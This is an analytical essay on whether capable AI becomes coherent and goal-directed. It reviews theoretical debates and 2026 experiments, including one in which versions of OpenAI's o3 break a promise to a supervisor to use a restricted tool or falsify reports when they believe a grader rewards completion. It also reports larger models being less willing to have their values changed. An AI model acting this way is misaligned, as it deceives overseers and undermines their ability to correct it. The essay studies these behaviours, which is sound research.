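The theorems have a problem of their own, which the alignment researcher Rohin Shah had raised three years earlier. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), argued that any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. Let h* be the complete history that actually occurs, including everything the agent does, and define

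U(h) = 1 if h = h*, and U(h) = 0 for every other history.

The agent scores a perfect 1 whatever it does. A robot that twitches at random maximizes a utility function of this kind, but nobody expects it to gather resources or resist shutdown. We therefore can't predict how an agent will behave if we know only that it maximizes some utility function. Shah still thought people were likely to build goal-directed AI, but he didn't think the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem was a reason to expect it.

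Ngo developed the problem in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He imagined someone who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the traveller's utility depends only on which city they are in, they have wasted $150. If it depends on the whole course of events, they may have wanted a round trip. No coherence theorem specifies which of these an agent must care about.

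Limiting utility to the state of the world at a single moment would exclude many ordinary goals. Ngo's example was an author who wants at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment may not show whether the author succeeded, because records can disappear or be false. Ngo thought that people who follow moral rules or try to be virtuous, as almost everyone does to some extent, also care about how events unfold. The traveller also never returns to quite the same state, since they are older. An observer has to decide which differences count, and the theorems provide no rule for this. Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions he had compared, but he stood by the broad argument.

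In a later comment on Shah's post, Yudkowsky replied that the objection misses how the argument works in practice, because almost any training that grades an AI on later outcomes will penalize strategies that run in circles, as evolution does in animals. This pressure applies even though an agent could in theory have wanted to go in circles. This is a good reason to expect coherence about whatever the training grades. But it is a prediction about how developers will train AI, as another commenter pointed out, and it does not follow from the theorems. Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) needs the same kind of prediction, because it assumes values over the state of the world at one final time.

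The commenter illustrated the gap with a class of teenagers running a pretend stock market. They don't care how much fake money they end up with, but they badly want the prices to show funny numbers such as 666. Anyone who did want the money could easily profit from their trades. A defender of coherence arguments answered that these teenagers would soon run out of money and coherent traders would then dominate the market. That reply works for markets, where losers drop out, but an AI without serious rivals might not face the same pressure.

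### Grace's force towards coherence

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepted Shah's point about logic but thought he concluded too much from it. She argued that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, because it can make some behaviours more likely than others. An observer can always invent a utility function that fits what an agent did, but the agent may still have conflicting preferences. Grace compared two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

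Grace's example of an incoherent AI is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less access than the original $5 membership gave. If the assistant wants the user to have both money and a good membership, it has a reason to change how it makes these choices. Its developers have a similar reason to fix it, and a less wasteful competitor might replace it.

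Grace then argued that such repairs usually make an agent more goal-directed. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on one value, such as twelve, and is unlikely to start wanting one elaborate sequence of trades for its own sake. Once the inconsistency is gone, the agent wastes less effort and pursues much the same goals harder.

Grace admitted that nobody knows how strong the force toward coherence is. It has evidently not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and people still make the choices Allais described, which violate expected utility theory. This fits Ngo's objection, since a weak force could leave the first AIs above human level far from coherent. But developers can retrain an AI far faster than evolution can change a species, so the force may be stronger on AIs than it has been on humans.

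Ngo had a more basic complaint about claims that anything with goals has reason to become an expected utility maximizer. He thought they were more unclear than false, because nobody knows enough about minds to say what the internal preferences are. He compared designing AI from utilities to designing an artificial liver from health points, the measure of how close a video-game character is to dying. Grace also found it unclear what should count as a preference inside an incoherent creature.

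### Thornley's agent with gaps in its preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a different objection to the theorems in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He disputed the claim that any agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse for it in some respect and better in none. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve such losses. Money-pump arguments do, but they depend on assumptions that Thornley doubted. He concentrated on completeness, the requirement that an agent be able to compare any two options.

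Let A be a Fabergé egg, A− the same egg minus a dollar, and B a long-lost wedding album. The agent prefers A to A− but cannot rank B against either. This differs from indifference because someone indifferent between A and B would choose A if it came with an extra dollar, while this agent still couldn't decide.

In the money pump, the agent starts with A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A−. Its preferences allow both swaps, so it could end up with A− when it could have kept A. Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, it refuses A− and keeps B. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A− to B.

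Thornley proved that the policy never forces such an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can work out what it would do later. This agent avoids every money pump for completeness but still isn't an expected utility maximizer. Thornley's result also weakens the arguments for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's money pumps for those assume completeness.

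Some critics objected to the title, saying that Yudkowsky had used "coherence theorem" loosely, for any result that links avoiding some kind of self-defeating choice to some kind of consistency, and that such results exist. A more substantial reply was to ask for a realistic case in which a powerful, economically useful AI would have gaps like these without behaving stupidly. Thornley's argument shows that such an AI is possible and need not lose anything by its own standards, but not that training would produce one.

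Ngo's later posts suggest one way that gaps could arise. He describes an agent as a coalition of goals that cooperate and compete, rather than as the owner of a single utility function. Suppose a coalition has two members, one that cares about the egg and one that cares about the album, and it prefers one option to another only when both members agree. Both like money, so the coalition prefers A to A−. They disagree about whether the album is better than either egg, so the coalition has exactly the preferences in Thornley's example. Such a coalition might not last, since its members might agree on an exchange rate and start to act like a single maximizer. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023) also rejects the single fixed goal, though as a low-confidence speculation. It suggests that humans and animals are better described by values that influence decisions differently in different contexts.

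### Byrnes on preferences about more than the future

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), alignment researcher Steven Byrnes reconsidered Yudkowsky's example of a diner who keeps paying to swap pizza slices. He imagined that the diner doesn't care about pizza at all and enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen, so the payments buy cheap entertainment. The usual argument that the swaps are self-defeating assumes that the diner cares about which slice they end up with.

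Byrnes therefore distinguished preferences about the state of the world after a course of action from preferences that also depend on what happens along the way. He thought an AI with only the first kind would tend not to let people switch it off. He sketched an AI that scores each plan on how many paperclips it will produce and on whether humans remain in control throughout, then combines the scores. A plan that seizes power now and returns it in fifty years would get a low second score, even though humans would be in control at the end. Byrnes noted that people have both kinds of preference and still invented rocket engines, a point close to Ngo's objection.

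A commenter doubted that Byrnes's distinction was enough, because an AI that wants to be off whenever someone presses the switch may try to influence whether anyone presses it. A reader also pointed out that earlier papers on the problem had already defined utility over histories. Byrnes conceded that he had not read one of them, but he thought the MIRI conversations were strong evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares expected powerful AIs to care only about long-term results.

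When Byrnes returned to the subject in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he expected superintelligent AI to have some preferences about future states, but thought it could have other kinds of preferences too. He considered three reasons why these other kinds might disappear.

- **Competition between AIs.** AIs that care only about results might defeat the rest. Byrnes replied that the first superintelligence could prevent rivals from arising even if its motives were mixed.
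- **Conflict within one AI.** As an AI reflects on its preferences, those about results might crowd out the others. Byrnes thought this was probably wrong or overstated, since someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend applies their full intelligence to being one.
- **Training.** Selection for high reward might favour an AI that single-mindedly pursues reward. Byrnes considered this a real danger with the usual reward functions, and hoped that researchers could design others that work more like the sources of human compassion.

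Byrnes's first answer supports only part of Ngo's case. He wrote that von Neumann, like all humans, was not a pure consequentialist, but that an AI equal to a million very fast copies of him could still prevent any other AI from ever arising. On this view, a mind can be extremely dangerous without being a pure consequentialist.

One commenter objected that Yudkowsky had never limited utility to future states. Yudkowsky's explainer usually states or clearly implies what the agent in each example cares about, and its discussion of the Allais paradox doesn't rule out valuing certainty for its own sake. Byrnes remained unconvinced, but added a note that he might have misread Yudkowsky.

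The same commenter gave a stronger version of the argument about conflict within an AI. An AI that wants more people to live will build successors that want the same, but an AI whose only rule is not to commit murder itself might build a successor without that rule, much as someone disgusted by insects is happy for another person to pick them up. Byrnes answered that an AI could want people to stay in control continuously, whoever or whatever is acting. It would have reason to pass that preference on, even though it is not only about the distant future.

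## What measurements of AI models show about coherence

In 2021, neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky could measure whether minds become more coherent as they become more capable. Researchers can now test this on AI models, because developers release models of very different ability and a program can ask each one the same question hundreds of times.

Researchers may mean any of three properties by coherence, and what their measurements show depends on which one they mean. The first is consistent preferences in the sense of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which excludes circular preferences and contradictory choices between gambles. The second is low scatter, which means that a model does much the same thing each time it attempts a task. The third is coordination over a long task, which means that later actions build on earlier ones. An agent can have one of these without the others. A student who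 badly wants to pass an exam will still guess differently each time on questions that are too hard. A faulty robot that welds every car door a centimetre too low shows no scatter, but we wouldn't say it has consistent preferences. A homeowner may know exactly what they want and still coordinate the work badly, laying the floor before the pipes.

### Preferences that fit a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested the preferences of 23 language models over 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated the questions with the order swapped and used the answers to estimate how likely the model was to choose one outcome over the other.

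They then looked for utilities that would explain these choices. Their statistical model treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and predicts

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the parrot has a mean of 1, the alternative has a mean of 0, and each has a variance of ½, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. The researchers scored coherence by how often the fitted utilities predicted a model's usual choice in comparisons they had left out of the fitting.

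Larger models scored higher on coherence. The largest had circular preferences (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves. Yudkowsky predicted this tendency in 2021, so these results count in his favour.

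These results are weaker evidence than they could be, because the method hides some kinds of incoherence. Thornley's agent, which cannot rank the egg against the album, would still have to answer "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a forced choice doesn't show whether a model prefers one option or can't rank them. Averaging over both orders of the options also hides incoherence. A model that always answers "A" contradicts itself when the order changes, but its average comes out at 50%, which looks like indifference.

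A model's stated preferences may also differ from the ones that guide its actions. The researchers asked the models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. More capable models did so more often, but even the largest didn't in nearly 40% of cases, and many of those could be the kind of deviation Ngo had in mind.

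One deviation from coherence grew with model size. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after one to sixty months, and found that the choices of larger, more capable models increasingly fitted hyperbolic discounting, the pattern common in humans. They took this as a sign that the models give considerable weight to the distant future. But hyperbolic discounting is also a standard example of how an agent can come to reverse its own plans. Suppose an agent divides the value of a sum by one plus the number of months until it arrives. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 next month, because 1,000 is more than 1,500/2, or 750. If both payments are a year further away, it prefers the $1,500, because 1,500/14 is about 107 and 1,000/13 is about 77. It therefore plans to wait for the $1,500, but changes its mind once the year has passed.

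The results on power are mixed too. The more capable models, which were also more coherent, liked power gained without force about as much as weaker models did, and they disliked coercive power more strongly. This counts against the idea that coherence brings a desire for power. But the more capable models were less willing to have their values changed in future, although the researchers stressed that this doesn't show that current models resist such changes. Developers train models to give acceptable answers about violence, so stated dislike of coercion is weak evidence about whether a model would use it if given the opportunity.

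### Scatter between attempts

In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence, the idea that as entities become more intelligent, their behaviour becomes less coherent and harder to describe by a single goal. He asked one group of people to rank AI models, animals, famous humans and organizations by intelligence, and other people to rank them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This extends Ngo's observation well beyond humans, but the rankings are opinions, and a simple creature may seem coherent only because it can do so little.

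Sohl-Dickstein then helped to test the theory on AI. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the target, and variance is the scatter of its answers around their own average:

error = bias² + variance

Their measure, variance-based incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance. The table shows how it works when the target is 0.

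| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| Half 2, half −2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Half 1, half 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% |

If the correct answer is 0, a model that always answers 2 is perfectly coherent by this measure. A model that answers 0 half the time and 1 the other half has an eighth of the squared error, but it counts as less coherent because half of its error comes from variation among its answers.

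The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, usually with at least thirty attempts at each question. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about how an AI would behave in situations relevant to safety. On questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions, more of their error came from variance. These questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer attempts than in the shorter ones, although both were about equally accurate.

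That doesn't prove that thinking for longer causes the scatter. A model may write more on attempts where it has already gone wrong. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced variance-based incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts reduced it further.

Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, they ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it through a long sequence of steps.

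They predicted from these results that advanced AIs will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Several readers on LessWrong thought this went too far. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* called the technical definition of incoherence uninteresting and accused the researchers of blurring it with the ordinary meaning of the word. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argued that the experiments can't support the conclusion because the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models tested. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepted the basic finding but wanted to divide the scatter into failures with different causes and remedies.

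In a reply to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the paper's authors conceded that the term "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated the implications. The author suggested that something like "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and listed two other kinds of coherence that the paper had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within one attempt resemble each other.

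The concession matters for Ngo's objection because the number of errors is closer to what Yudkowsky meant by coherence, and the larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. The scatter in their remaining errors fits Yudkowsky's view as well as Ngo's, since even a mind devoted to one goal has to guess when it doesn't know how to reach it. The models are also much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

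Another reason for caution is that Hägele and colleagues chose tasks on which the training objective and the intended one were much the same. They warned that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve.

### What reinforcement learning selects

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies an error of that consistent kind. When an automated grader supplies the rewards in reinforcement learning, a model may learn to do either what the developers want or whatever it expects the grader to reward. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

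To tell them apart, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needed that tool to finish the task.

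An early version of o3 broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

In the study, the late versions also sided more with the grader on harmless matters of coding style when it conflicted with users, developers or a fictional EU law. Their choices changed little when those other authorities conflicted with one another. According to a summary of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the honesty result held in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports for a regulator.

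The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

Yudkowsky expected training to find general patterns before narrow ones. Højmark and colleagues similarly explain their result by saying that following the grader earns high scores in many different environments, so more training makes a model more likely to discover and rely on this strategy. The late version of o3 also resembles the merchant who is honest only when it is profitable. Ngo had hoped that developers could instil obedience by rewarding it, but this experiment shows how such training could produce something else that earns the same rewards.

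But following a grader falls far short of steering the future. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it pursues approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, and their test does not distinguish the two. They also allow that a model may seek reward in some situations and not in others. A model that pursues a high score in coding tasks but behaves quite differently in conversation would still depart from coherent consequentialism in the way Ngo described.

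### Why general strategies spread

Other work from 2026 describes the selection mathematically. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that an equation from evolutionary biology applies to language models. For any trait that an observer can recognise in a model's answers, one step of training changes its average level by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is the amount of the trait in an answer, ω is the factor by which training changes that answer's probability, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. Suppose a model gives four answers equally often, two right and two wrong, and training multiplies each right answer's probability by 1.5 and each wrong answer's by 0.5. A trait found in both right answers and neither wrong one goes from appearing 50% of the time to 75%, even if it didn't help make them right. A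 trait found in one right and one wrong answer stays at 50%.

Researchers trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. The experiment supports Yudkowsky's warning to Ngo about such side effects of optimization, but the trait that carried over was deference to another person's suggestions, which is hardly a step towards a mind that searches for ways to steer the world.

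A trait that never appears in a model's answers cannot spread in this way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that researchers could predict how behaviours would change during reinforcement learning from how common they were beforehand and how much the reward favoured them (their average advantage). In the report's formula, a behaviour gains weight in proportion to its frequency times its average advantage. A behaviour that appears in half of all attempts with an advantage of 0.2 therefore gains as much at first as one that appears in a tenth of them with an advantage of 1. This qualifies the claim that training finds general patterns first, because a narrow habit that a model has picked up from human writing can initially gain weight faster than a general strategy that the model rarely tries.

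Varied training can offset that head start. If a model spends equal time training on each of ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one earns rewards a tenth of the time, while a strategy that works on all ten earns them throughout. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a framework for measuring such pressures and predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. In an earlier toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training could also make reward-seeking dominant, even when it was very rare at the start.

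This is the closest current research comes to Yudkowsky's claim about what developers will find by default, since developers do want AIs that can handle many kinds of task. It does not show which general strategy will prevail. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favour equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says the misbehaviour of current models is "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly resembles an effort to score well.

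### A superhuman mathematician

In 2021, both Yudkowsky and Ngo thought an AI might excel at mathematics without being very agentic. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", Understanding AI newsletter, November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026).

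The proof shows that an AI can reach this level in mathematics without first taking over the world, as both men had thought possible. It doesn't show that a superhuman mathematician can work without agency, because Claude isn't the specialised prover that Yudkowsky had in mind. It is a general-purpose model that also writes software and carries out long tasks for its users.

The proof is better evidence of coordination over a long task. It has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and all the steps have to fit together. Yudkowsky used a long calculation as an example of this kind of coherence. But Lean also makes coordination easier, because it rejects faulty steps and the system can then try again. Hägele and colleagues point out that scatter usually builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it, and that real-world actions often can't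 be reversed. For example, an AI negotiating a contract has nothing like Lean to catch a bad offer before the other side hears it.

The proof is even less informative about what Claude was trying to achieve. An AI that wanted to know the truth, one that wanted a high score, and one that simply did what Alpöge asked could all have written the same 17 million lines. To tell them apart, researchers would need a task on which the three would act differently, as Højmark and colleagues did when they made o3 choose between finishing its work and keeping its promise.
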